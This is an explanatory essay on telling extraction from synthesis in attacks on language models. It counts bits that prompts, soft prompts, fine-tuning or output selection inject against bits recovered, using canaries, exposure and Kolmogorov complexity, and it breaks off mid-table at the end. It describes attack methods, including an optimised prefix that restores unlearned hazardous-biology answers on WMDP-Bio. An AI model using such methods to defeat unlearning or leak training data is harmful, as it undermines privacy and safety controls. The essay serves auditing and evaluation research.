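# Counting the information an attack injects against the information it extracts

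## Why a successful attack does not show where the information came from

A large language model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of words, and in doing so it stores regularities of language, facts, skills, and some passages word for word. To find out what a particular model holds, researchers mostly attack it. They look for a prompt, train a small add-on, or train the model a little further, until a secret, a passage or an ability appears in the output. But an attack can also carry information into the model, and one that carries in enough can produce the target from a model that never held it. The result is an extraction if the model already held the information and a synthesis if the attack supplied it. One way to tell them apart is to count the bits of information the attack put in and the bits that came out.

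The simplest form of synthesis is a prompt that asks the model to repeat the text it contains. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, tested this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model whose training text is public. They took 50-token openings (a token is a word or a piece of one) from 3,000 Wikipedia entries in the training data, and the openings of 3,000 entries newer than the training data. The prompt told the model to repeat the text exactly and output nothing else, and a trial succeeded only if the output matched character for character. The model reproduced 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the new ones. With samples of this size, each rate could be off by almost two points either way, so the half-point difference is within sampling error.

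The first half of that experiment produced about 2,100 exact reproductions of training text. None of them is evidence that the model had stored anything, because the prompt already contained the text.

Researchers noticed the difficulty early. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, called a string extractable if some prefix, meaning text placed in front of it, makes the string the model's most likely continuation. In a footnote they concede that "Repeat the following sentence" then makes any string at all count as known to the model. Banning that wording does not help, since one can ask for the sentence in lower case instead. They settled for using only short prefixes. The definition in Nasr, Carlini and colleagues' *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) allows any prompt that an attacker can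 build without access to the training set, and Cooper and colleagues point out that repeat prompts satisfy it as well. (An attacker may have the passage from a library, after all.)

### How a model produces text

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Given a sequence of tokens, the weights determine a probability for every token that might come next. In an example from Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), "cat" may get a higher probability than "moon" after "The dog barked at the". To generate text, software uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

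The rule for picking the next token is separate from the model. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output each time, unless small numerical differences between machines change the result. Sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, so "Harry" may be followed by "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next.

The decoding rule matters a good deal when someone reports that a model "produced" a passage. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, while sampling reproduces it with probability $0.9^{50}$, or roughly once in 194 tries.

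### Bits and surprisal

Measuring probabilities in bits lets us add instead of multiplying small numbers. If a predictor gives an outcome probability $p$, the outcome's surprisal is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. A fair coin toss has a surprisal of 1 bit whichever way it lands. For someone with no idea of the answer to a four-option multiple-choice question, $p$ is 1/4 and the right answer has a surprisal of 2 bits. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.9, the surprisal is only 0.15 bits, and if it gives that option 0.01, the surprisal is 6.6 bits.

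An answer key to 20 four-choice questions gives 40 bits of information to someone who would otherwise guess blindly, and the 50-token passage above has a surprisal of 7.6 bits.

An answer's surprisal, measured in bits, always depends on the predictor. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use the example of asking what 2 to the power of 100 is. The 31-digit answer has a surprisal of about 103 bits for a predictor that treats every digit as equally likely, but almost none for one that can multiply reliably. Any claim about how many bits came out of a model therefore has to specify the predictor used to measure them.

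### What an attack can carry in

A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens from the model's vocabulary, though one optimised by a search algorithm is often gibberish. Cooper and colleagues ran such a search against Llama 2 13B, which Meta released in 2023. Their target was a 23-token sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA finals, so the model cannot have memorised it. The search still found a 22-token prompt that gave the sentence's tokens a geometric mean probability above 0.9, which leaves less than 3.5 bits of surprisal for the whole sentence.

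Cooper and colleagues were testing an earlier criterion from Schwarzschild and colleagues, under which extraction succeeds when the prompt is shorter than the target. They had relaxed one part of it, requiring a high probability instead of an exact match under greedy decoding. The Brunson sentence passed with a prompt that contained "allowed", "worst", "think" and "possible scenario", all from the target. A famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky also passed, with a prompt of 14 tokens for a target of 17. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but passing the test is not evidence that it did.

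A model first turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. An attacker with access to the model's internals can train these numbers directly instead of choosing tokens, and the resulting vectors are called a soft prompt. A soft prompt can hold much more information than the same number of tokens, enough that researchers have used soft prompts to make models output random strings.

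Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new examples, which changes its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a variant that needs less compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, which consists of two thin matrices whose product the software adds to a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536. The adapter is small compared with the model, but it can easily hold a 40-bit answer key.

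An attacker can inject information by selecting among outputs, which is easier to overlook than information in the prompt. If an attacker runs a prompt 1,024 times and uses knowledge of the target to keep the one output that matches it, that choice adds up to 10 bits, even if the prompt contains nothing relevant.

Some of these attacks test unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen information. If fine-tuning brings the deleted facts back, they may have survived in the weights, or the fine-tuning examples may have reintroduced them.

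### Three places an output can come from

With the repeat prompt, the attack supplies all of the output. With arithmetic, the output can come from the model's general ability to predict. Morris and colleagues note that a model can give the sum of two numbers even if that sum never appeared in its training data.

The remaining source is the model's memory of a particular item. Carlini and colleagues found it in GPT-2, an OpenAI model, by generating many samples and picking out those with suspiciously high probability. More than 600 of the 1,800 candidates were verbatim training text. Some of the extracted strings were 128-bit identifiers that each occurred in only one training document. If such an identifier is random, a guess has a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of being correct, and general ability does not improve those odds. Memorisation in this sense is information about a particular training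 item beyond what general predictability explains.

Real experiments mix the three. Cooper's (2026) *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* critiques one such experiment, reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* by Liu and colleagues. They fine-tuned three leading models on novels, then tested them on copyrighted books not used in the fine-tuning. For each excerpt of a few hundred words, another model wrote a detailed plot summary about half as long. The fine-tuned model then made 100 attempts to write the excerpt from its summary. Every run of five or more words that matched text anywhere in the book counted towards coverage, which reached 85–90% for some books.

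A five-word match such as "two cups on the table" (Cooper's invented example) could come from the model's memory of the book, from ordinary English, or from the summary, which has already mentioned the cups. Liu and colleagues removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but that does not catch a phrase the model reassembles from scattered words of the summary. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, are genuine extraction. He also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning can reveal a great deal of memorised text, since earlier experiments had extracted passages of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT that way. But he objects that without the same test on books the models had never seen, nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is genuine extraction.

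### Two questions

A successful attack does not show whether the attack or the model supplied the information. Even if the model did, the output may have been memorised or merely predictable. For example, a prompt for 2 to the power of 100 contains a handful of characters, and the response contains 31 digits. The model plainly supplied something, but it could have either calculated the number or recalled it.

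The New York Times and OpenAI have argued in court, without numbers, over where the information came from. OpenAI said the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts, as Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results* (2024) reported. OpenAI also said the newspaper had fed in portions of the articles it was trying to extract, according to the filing quoted in The Decoder's *The New York Times allegedly paid someone to hack OpenAI's models*. The newspaper replied that the first few words or sentences of an article were enough, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reported. OpenAI's first complaint matters much less than its second. Choosing one of 50,000 outputs adds at most 16 bits, which is very little next to a news article. Pasted text can add far more, so it matters how much of the output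 that text already contained or revealed.

The Munich Regional Court had to address both questions in its November 2025 judgment on a suit over song lyrics that GEMA, a German music collecting society, had brought against OpenAI. GEMA had used prompts as simple as a request for the chorus of a named song. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the judges held that control over an output can pass to a user who provokes it, but that such simple prompts do not have that effect. PwC's summary of the ruling, *LG München*, reports that they also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. It is harder to rule out that a capable model could produce the same text without having seen the lyrics, because it is good at rhyme and cliché. Doing so requires a comparison with similar text from outside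 the training data. This explanation probably fails for a whole lyric too, but it often remains possible for a match of five words.

Privacy auditors need to know where information came from because a phone number in an output is a leak only if it came from the model's training data, not from the auditor's prompt or a lucky guess. Evaluators of unlearning need to know whether an attack found a remnant of the deleted information or taught it to the model again. Evaluators who fine-tune a model to find hidden abilities need to distinguish elicitation, which brings out an ability the model already had, from teaching, which gives it a new one. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI before the courts, and a German and a British ruling already conflict on whether a model itself contains a copy of the works in its training data.

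## What the comparison proves, and what it cannot prove

Counting bits can show that a model contributed something, because a short message can select only a limited number of outputs. If a model has fixed weights and uses greedy decoding, each prompt leads to exactly one output. An attacker limited to 10 bits can choose among 1,024 prompts, and so can produce at most 1,024 different outputs. If somebody then picks a number below a million at random, the chance that it is one of those outputs is at most about one in a thousand. If the attacker produces the number anyway, then probably either the model held some information about it or the attack carried more than 10 bits.

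### The counting bound

The general argument takes three steps. Let $b$ be the channel limit, meaning the most bits that the attack's form can carry.

1. A message of $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ possible values. A fixed model turns each value into one output, so the set $R$ of reachable outputs has at most $2^b$ members.
2. Someone draws the target $x$ from a reference distribution $q$, independently of the model. If a target has a surprisal of at least $b+k$ bits, its probability under $q$ is at most $2^{-(b+k)}$.
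3. At most $2^b$ reachable outputs can have a surprisal that high, so their probabilities add up to at most $2^b \cdot 2^{-(b+k)}$:

$$\Pr\left[x \in R \ \text{ and } -\log_2 q(x) \ge b+k\right] \le 2^{-k}.$$

The surplus $k$ is the recovered information minus the most the attack could have injected. Each additional bit halves the chance that a model with no information about the target could have produced the surplus.

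The result is much older than language models. In *Encoding Arguments*, Morin, Mulzer and Reddad (2016) call the version for equally likely targets folklore and credit the version for any distribution to Barron. They state both in terms of codes, where each item needs its own string of bits, so only a few items can have short strings. In an attack, the prompt is the code string and the model is the decoder.

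The codes can mix short and long strings as long as no string is the beginning of another. This matters in practice because prompts also vary in length. Suppose an attacker may use up to 20 tokens from a 32,000-token vocabulary, which allows about 299 bits, and succeeds with three. The auditor can count three tokens (44.9 bits) instead of 20, but must add the bits needed to specify the length. With 20 possible lengths, this adds 4.3 bits, for a total of 49.2.

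The derivation does not depend on how the attacker found the message. The bound is the same whether the attacker tries one prompt or all $2^b$, because $R$ already includes the output of every prompt.

The bound still holds if the attacker chooses a prompt and the software draws one output at random, because the model's output probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Choosing among $N$ runs still adds at most $\log_2 N$ bits to the attack's side.

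### A 12-digit canary and a single token

A canary is a random string that someone plants in training data so that its information content is known exactly. Suppose the canary is a random 12-digit number. There are $10^{12}$ possibilities, so its surprisal is 39.9 bits. An auditor who knows the number searches a 32,000-token vocabulary for a single token that makes the model print the number under greedy decoding, and finds one. The token can carry at most $\log_2 32{,}000 = 15.0$ bits.

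The surplus is 24.9 bits. A model that had never seen the canary would pass this test with probability at most $32{,}000/10^{12}$, or about 3 in 100 million.

Small changes to the test make a large difference:

| Attack | Recovered (bits) | Most it could inject (bits) | Surplus (bits) | Chance if the model knew nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One token | 39.9 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 3 in 100 million |
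| One token, one wrong digit allowed | 33.1 | 15.0 | 18.1 | 3 in a million |
| One token, best of 1,000 samples | 39.9 | 24.9 | 14.9 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Two tokens | 39.9 | 29.9 | 9.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three tokens | 39.9 | 44.9 | −5.0 | no bound |
| One soft vector | 39.9 | 65,536 | −65,496 | no bound |

The recovered count is lower in the second row because 109 numbers are within one digit of any given output, and accepting all of them subtracts $\log_2 109 = 6.8$ bits.

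In the last row, the auditor trains one soft vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each. This format has room for 1,644 different canaries, so producing one of them doesn't prove that the model had memorized it. A trained vector may carry far less information than its format allows, but an auditor has to measure that smaller amount before using it in the comparison.

### What has to be true before the number means anything

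The bound requires the target to be independent of the model unless the model learned it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) examine this condition closely in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, because they want evidence that would convince a judge that a developer trained on someone's data. They derive a bound similar to the counting bound. If a model never saw a text, the chance that some prompt from a set $\mathcal{P}$ produces it is at most roughly $|\mathcal{P}|/|\mathcal{U}|$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of outputs that could plausibly follow such prompts. Their bound assumes these outputs are about equally likely. Using surprisal removes that assumption, but the auditor then needs a believable $q$.

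The probability comes from the random draw of the target. A developer could argue that the model behaves oddly on one particular text by accident of training. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which this happens half the time, yet tests on other unseen texts would suggest an error rate of zero. This defence is weak against a random canary, because the accident would have to coincide with a number that someone drew without reference to the model.

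With ordinary text, extracting more information than the attack injects does not prove that a model was trained on a particular source. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter", and that a developer trained a model without any of the books. The model would still favour "Harry Potter", because it learned the name from Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites. The surplus information would come from the model, but it would not be evidence that the developer had trained on the books. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using random strings hidden in a web page's code, where nobody is likely to quote them.

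The auditor also has to count choices made after seeing results. Someone who plants 1,000 canaries and reports the one that worked should multiply the probability of a lucky success by 1,000, which reduces the evidence by about 10 bits.

The 3 in 100 million is the chance that a model that never saw the canary would succeed, not the chance that this model never saw it. A script that accidentally pastes the canary into the prompt would also produce a success, and such mistakes surely happen more often than 3 times in 100 million. Beyond 20 or 30 bits of surplus, checking the experiment for leaks is probably more useful than looking for a larger surplus.

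### The attacker's own knowledge sets a second limit

An attack can supply only information about the target that the attacker or the optimiser had access to. The source limit is the maximum number of bits of such information, and it can be much smaller than the channel limit.

Suppose the auditor in the soft vector example knows only the first four digits of the 12-digit canary. The auditor trains the vector to make the model print those four, lets the model continue, and submits one output to a colleague who knows the whole number. The vector can hold 65,536 bits, but the auditor had only $\log_2 10^4 = 13.3$ bits to put in it. If all 12 digits are right, the surplus is 26.6 bits. Without help from the model, the chance of guessing the other eight digits is 1 in 100 million.

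The formal version uses mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the surprisal of another. Let $X$ be the target, $S$ what the attacker knew about it, $M$ the attack and $f$ the model. The attacker computes $M$ from $S$ and $f$, perhaps with some random choices. One can split the information that $S$ and $M$ together give about $X$ in two ways:

$$I(X;S\mid f)+I(X;M\mid S,f)=I(X;M\mid f)+I(X;S\mid M,f).$$

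The second term on the left is zero, because to someone who has $S$ and $f$, the attack adds only coin tosses. The last term on the right cannot be negative. It follows that $I(X;M\mid f)\le I(X;S\mid f)$. This is the data-processing inequality, which holds because no amount of computation on a clue can add to what the clue reveals. If the model holds nothing about the target, the right-hand side is just what the attacker knew. And since $M$ has at most $2^b$ values, it also cannot carry more than $b$ bits. So

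$$\text{injected information} \le \min(\text{channel limit},\ \text{source limit}).$$

The smaller of the two limits constrains an attack. In the search that made Llama 2 produce Jalen Brunson's sentence, the optimiser had the whole sentence as its goal, so only the prompt's length, not the source limit, could have constrained the attack.

Averages can mislead here, however. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) shows that a secret can lose few bits on average and still be easy to guess. In one of its examples, applied to a 40-bit secret, an informant reveals the whole secret if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise reveals only that they are not. The mutual information is 5.2 bits, but one time in eight the attacker learns the whole secret. A second informant always reveals the last six bits, which is more information on average, but the attacker's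 chance of guessing the secret is only 1 in 17 billion.

The counting bound is therefore safe to use when the source limit is the logarithm of the number of different things the attacker could have learned. The first informant has about $2^{37}$ possible messages, so the source limit is 37 bits, the surplus is 3 bits, and the bound is one in eight, as it should be.

Feedback during the attack counts as knowledge too. Smith compares a password checker, which only confirms or rejects a guess, with a test that reveals whether a guess is too high or too low. After 1,000 tries with the checker, there are at most 1,001 possible sequences of responses, so the attacker has gained at most about 10 bits. With the second test, 40 tries are enough to find any 12-digit number. A training loss or similarity score computed from the target is more like the second test. An auditor who gives an optimiser such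 a score thousands of times should probably assume that the scores revealed the entire target.

### Attacker influence in computer security

Computer security researchers were measuring information in bits well before anyone attacked language models. They began with leakage, the amount that someone watching a program's public output can learn about its secret input. Banning all leakage is usually too strict because, as Smith points out, even rejecting a wrong password reveals that the guess was not the password. The field of quantitative information flow measures how much information leaks.

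In *Quantification of Integrity* (2010), Clarkson and Schneider adapt the measure of leakage to quantify how much information an attacker can put in. Their measure, contamination, is how much someone who sees a program's output and its trusted inputs can work out about the untrusted ones. The formula is the same as for leakage, with the labels exchanged. If the prompt is the untrusted input and the model's weights are the trusted input, contamination is very close to injected information.

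One of their examples shows why the calculation above conditioned on the model $f$. A program takes one trusted bit and one untrusted bit, both random, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The output alone reveals nothing about the untrusted bit, but someone who also sees the trusted bit can work out the untrusted bit exactly, so the contamination is 1 bit.

Suppose an attacker wants the output to equal a particular target bit. The attacker looks at the model's bit and picks the prompt bit accordingly. The prompt bit on its own is random and unrelated to the target, but together with the model's bit it determines the target. The same can happen with an optimised prompt that looks like gibberish. Zhang and colleagues list "random looking" prompts among the usual safeguards in extraction work. That safeguard makes sense for a prompt that someone chose without knowing the target,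 but it fails for one that an optimiser chose using the target. The channel limit avoids this problem because it counts every prompt of the permitted form, regardless of how it looks.

Contamination also does not rule out a contribution from the model. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs its trusted and untrusted inputs side by side, so the output contains the attacker's material and all of the trusted input. A model can likewise output a paragraph that is half copied from the prompt and half from memory.

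When an attack uses several prompts, adding up the contamination of each run may overstate the total, since a later run can carry bits that an earlier one already carried. For an auditor, this error is on the safe side because it makes a surplus harder to obtain.

Newsome, McCamant and Song built a tool that measures an attacker's influence on real programs. According to Clarkson and Schneider, it takes the logarithm of the number of outputs the attacker can cause, which is the size of $R$ in bits. *NIFuzz* (2025) presents a tool that estimates how much a program can leak by running it on many generated inputs. This tool gives a strict lower bound on channel capacity, along with an estimate for large leaks. A lower bound can help prove that a leak exists, but it cannot serve as the channel limit in an extraction test, where the auditor has to be sure that the attack could not have carried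 more. Prompt length times bits per token is a crude limit, but it suits this test because it errs by overstating the capacity.

### The same comparison as a question about programs

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a string without mentioning probability. The complexity of $x$, $C(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$. If the program can also read the model's weights $\theta$, the shortest length is $C(x\mid\theta)$. The information the model holds about $x$ is the difference,

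$$I(x;\theta)=C(x)-C(x\mid\theta).$$

Morris and colleagues define memorisation in this way, and subtract whatever a reference model already provides. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to tasks, using the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on $C(x\mid\theta)$. The prompt, together with the software that runs the model, is a program that reads $\theta$ and outputs $x$. If the prompt has $b$ bits and the software has $c$, then $C(x\mid\theta)\le b+c$, so the model holds at least $C(x)-b-c$ bits about $x$.

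The constant $c$ depends on the programming language. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat Python and all its libraries as part of the machine, so the code for running a model adds almost nothing to a program's length. A difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters for those of their programs that are over a million bits long, but it would far exceed the information in a 40-bit canary. The counting bound avoids the constant because the auditor must fix the model, the software and the permitted attacks independently of which target is drawn.

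No algorithm can compute $C(x)$ for every string. Any program that prints $x$ shows that $C(x)$ is at most that program's length, but there might always be a shorter one. The auditor needs only an upper bound on $C(x\mid\theta)$ but needs a lower bound on $C(x)$, and a failure to compress $x$ does not provide one. For example, most compression software would fail to compress the digits of $2^{100}$, although a program of a few characters prints them.

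Random canaries avoid this problem. Short programs are scarce, so by the counting argument fewer than about one in 1,000 of the 12-digit numbers can have a program more than 10 bits shorter than 39.9 bits. (This assumes that no program is the beginning of another, and it leaves out the additive constant.) The auditor cannot compute the complexity of the canary, but knows that it was drawn at random and can therefore conclude that its complexity is probably not far below 39.9 bits. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a paragraph of a novel was produced, so the auditor has to rely on a reference model, whose surprisal is another upper bound on the length of the paragraph's shortest description.

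### A deficit does not show synthesis

A positive surplus shows that the model contributed information, provided the assumptions hold. If the surplus is negative, the attack had enough capacity to supply the target itself, but it may not have used all of that capacity, so the model may still have contributed.

Suppose the canary appeared in training after the four-token phrase "The access code is", and an auditor who types that phrase gets the 12 digits back. The channel limit is 59.9 bits, 20 more than the canary's surprisal, so the count shows a deficit. But the prompt contained no information about the digits, and the model recalled all 12. Using the source limit instead could still make this test valid if the auditor can show that whoever wrote the prompt did not know the number.

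*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares the information injected and extracted in a real attack. Łucki and colleagues had attacked an unlearned model with a 100-token prefix, optimised on fewer than ten examples. With the prefix in front of each question, the model correctly answered nearly 55% of WMDP-Bio, a test of about 1,300 four-option questions on hazardous biology. Feng and colleagues estimate that the correct answers amount to $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430$ bits, while a 100-token prefix from a 32,000-token vocabulary can hold about 1,500 bits.

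The first figure is too high, so the two are not as close as they look. Blind guessing gets a quarter of the answers right, and in principle a message of about 380 bits could raise a blind guesser to 55%. The prefix could hold almost four times that many bits. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the prefix reactivated old knowledge or introduced new knowledge, which is the right conclusion when the prefix could hold more information than the improvement required.

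The answers to nine questions are worth only 18 bits, far less than 380, but 18 bits is not a valid source limit because the optimiser had another source. Its objective also rewarded prefixes that made the model's internal activations resemble those of the original model, before unlearning, and the original model knew many of the answers. Those activations consist of thousands of numbers per token, although they may have passed on very little of the answer key.

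Feng and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of injection. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio questions until it overfitted, optimised a prefix on that model using seven questions, and then used the prefix with the original Llama model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret the rise as a sign that a prompt can inject knowledge. It may be, but nobody had removed any knowledge from the original model, so the prefix could also have brought out answers it already had or made it better at multiple-choice questions. Optimising a second prefix on the original model with the same seven questions would show how much of the 14-point rise depends on the overfitted model.

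Showing synthesis requires a case where the attack works even though the model could not have contained the target. The repeat prompt provided such a case when it worked on Wikipedia entries newer than the model.

### A surplus does not show memory

Even a large surplus can come from a model's ordinary competence. Zhang and colleagues mention the prompt "1 2 3 4", after which one continuation is much more likely than any other. Suppose a model continues the sequence up to 104. The continuation has 200 digits, so if the reference distribution treats every digit as equally likely, the surprisal is 664 bits. The prompt has four digits and three spaces, so even at one token per character it can carry at most 105 bits.

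The surplus is about 560 bits, but the model only needed to know how to count.

The trouble lies in the reference distribution, which predicts such text much worse than a capable model does. Let $q$ be the reference distribution and $p$ the predictions of the best available model that never saw the target. Then

$$-\log_2 q(x) = -\log_2 p(x) + \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The last term is the part of the surprisal that better prediction alone would remove. The surplus includes all of it, even though it has nothing to do with memory of the particular text.

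Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that a 10-token prompt can carry 150 bits and the model responds with a 50-token passage. Under a small reference model, the passage takes 5 bits per token to encode, or 250 bits in total. That is 100 bits more than the prompt can carry, which looks like overwhelming evidence of memorization. But a reference model as capable as the one under attack, and not trained on the passage, would need only 3 bits per token, or 150 bits, which leaves no surplus.

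Both calculations are correct. The first shows that the attacked model contains information that the small one lacks, which could be English grammar, the conventions of the genre or the passage itself. This ambiguity does not arise for a random canary, but for any other text, the weaker the reference model is, the less informative the surplus is.

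## Measuring the information recovered

Recovered information is the number of bits needed to specify the attack's output to someone who has only a reference model. The count is exact for a random canary, and a short formula gives it for multiple-choice answers. For ordinary text, an auditor can only estimate it, and the estimate is usually too high.

### Random canaries and exposure

An attack that prints a random 12-digit canary has recovered 39.9 bits. But a model can also hold part of a canary without ever printing it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced exposure to measure this. They sort all the strings that the canary could have been, from the most to the least probable under the model, and find the canary's position in the list, which they call its rank. With $|\mathcal{R}|$ possible strings,

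$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}.$$

In one experiment, researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. Of the $10^9$ possible nine-digit numbers, the model gave this one the highest probability, so its rank was 1 and its exposure was $\log_2 10^9 = 29.9$ bits. If it had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been 19.9 bits.

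Exposure is a surplus in the sense of the counting bound. Someone who picks the canary out of the model's top 1,000 guesses supplies at most 10 bits, and the other 19.9 come from the model. If the model was not trained on the canary, every rank is equally likely, so the probability that exposure is at least $k$ bits is at most $2^{-k}$.

Small exposures are therefore weak evidence on their own. Carlini and colleagues measured an exposure of 3 bits after one pass through the training data, but one in eight canaries that the model had never seen would score at least that high by chance. Their stronger evidence is that exposure jumped each time training reached the canary. In Google's Smart Compose, which suggests text for emails, a canary that they inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10 bits. That ranked it in the top thousandth of the candidates, much too low for their extraction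 methods to find it.

A prompt can fail to produce a canary even when the canary's exposure is high. After "The random number is", the most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding would have got the first digit wrong. For this reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which tests fine-tuned models, measures exposure and recovery separately.

The list of candidates must also be realistic. Carlini and colleagues trained models on Enron employees' emails and extracted two credit card numbers and a social security number. Sixteen random digits would contain 53.2 bits, but the last digit of a card number is a checksum of the others, which leaves at most 49.8 bits. Knowing which bank issued the card would lower the figure further.

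Ranking $10^{16}$ candidates one by one is impractical, so the auditor has to estimate the canary's rank. One way is to score a random sample. If the canary beats all of a million random candidates, its exposure is probably around 20 bits or more, but the auditor cannot tell from the sample how much more. The other way is to fit a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolate. The extrapolated figure has no upper limit. Carlini and colleagues report an exposure of 32 for the social security number, although nine digits contain at most 29.9 bits. The excess helps indicate how firmly the model has memorised something. With canaries of about 30 bits, extraction always worked above an estimated exposure of 33 and never below 31. When counting recovered bits, though, the auditor should cap the estimate at the number of bits the canary contains.

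### Ordinary text

The information recovered in a passage of ordinary text is the passage's surprisal under the reference model. The reference model should be given the same context as the attacked model. If the auditor prompts with the preceding page of a novel, that page already reveals the characters' names and the scene, and a reference model without it will assign high surprisal to details that the page makes predictable.

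This applies to context that the auditor fixed without using the target. An optimised prompt may work as a code that only the attacked model can decode, so the auditor should leave it out of the reference's context and count its bits as injected.

Morris and colleagues turn this into a measure of memory. Their unintended memorisation is the length of the shortest description of a text given the reference model, minus the length given both the reference and the model under test. They estimate these lengths from the probabilities that the two models assign:

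$$\text{mem}(x) = -\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \log_2 \max\{p_{\text{ref}}(x),\, p_{\text{model}}(x)\}.$$

Suppose a passage costs 150 bits under the reference and 10 under the model. The model has memorised 140 bits of it. If the passage costs 170 bits under the model, the maximum selects the reference, and the result is zero instead of minus 20. (A real code would need one more bit to say which of the two models to use.)

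The formula has the same form as a surplus. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can encode a text in roughly $-\log_2 p_{\text{model}}(x)$ bits, from which anyone with the model can restore it. Like an attack prompt, those bits let someone recover the text from the model, but they do so much more efficiently. Morris and colleagues expect optimised prompts to compress badly and often to be longer than the text they produce. A prompt attack that shows no surplus is therefore weak evidence that the model has memorised nothing.

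Adding up the bits for several passages is safe only if the passages are independent given the reference. Morris and colleagues prove that, for independent samples, the sum of the individual amounts does not on average exceed the amount the model holds about the whole dataset. A chorus that appears three times in a song or overlapping windows of a book would break this assumption.

### How the reference changes the count

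The reference can be exact for random strings. Morris and colleagues trained some models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained exactly $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. For ordinary text, the choice of reference can change the measured information severalfold.

Take again the 50-token passage that cost 250 bits under a small reference and 150 under a capable one, and suppose that it costs 10 under the attacked model. The first row below follows from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and the other rates are invented but plausible:

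| Reference | Bits per token | Recovered (bits) | Apparent memorisation (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every token equally likely | 15.0 | 748 | 738 |
| Token frequencies only | 10 | 500 | 490 |
| Small language model | 5 | 250 | 240 |
| Model as capable as the attacked one | 3 | 150 | 140 |
| The same model, given the preceding page | 2.4 | 120 | 110 |

Every row uses the same passage and attacked model. At least 628 of the 738 bits in the first row are vocabulary, grammar and context that the reference lacked. Subtracting the 150-bit prompt from the recovered bits gives a surplus of 598 bits in the first row and a deficit of 30 in the last.

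The last row may still be too high. If texts really come from a distribution $p$ and the reference predicts with $q$, the average surprisal is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log_2 q(x)\right] = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $H(p)$ is the average information the texts really contain and $D(p\,\|\,q)$, the relative entropy, is the cost of predicting with the wrong distribution. That cost is never negative, so on average any reference gives an upper bound. For a single passage the reference may get lucky and come in below the true surprisal, but the chance that it does so by $k$ bits or more is at most $2^{-k}$.

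This error biases the result towards showing extraction. The obvious precaution is to try several capable references that have not seen the passage and use the lowest surprisal.

A reference trained on the passage under test causes the opposite error. Morris and colleagues used such references in their experiments on text. If the reference has also memorised the passage, the subtraction hides the memorisation in the model under test. A large difference is then even stronger evidence of memorisation, but a small one could mean that both models have memorised the passage. If the text is famous, every capable reference may have been trained on it.

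### Multiple-choice answers

Counting 2 bits for each correct answer to a four-option question overstates the information recovered, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose an attack raises a model to 70% on 100 such questions. This method credits the attack with 140 bits, but it would also credit a blind guesser with about 50 bits for getting about 25 answers right without recovering any information.

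A better measure is the number of bits about the answer key that a blind guesser would need to score 70%. Telling the guesser 60 of the answers takes 120 bits and would be enough, since guessing the other 40 would add about 10 correct answers. A cleverer code needs far fewer bits because it does not have to control which answers are wrong.

To find the minimum, start with the 2 bits of uncertainty about each answer and subtract what remains after seeing the model's choice. If the model is right with probability $a$, there is still uncertainty about whether it is right, which is worth $h(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$ bits. With probability $1-a$ it is wrong, and then it takes another $\log_2 3$ bits to say which of the other three options is correct. The information per question is

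$$2 - h(a) - (1-a)\log_2 3.$$

| Accuracy | Bits per question | Bits per 100 questions | Counting 2 bits per correct answer |
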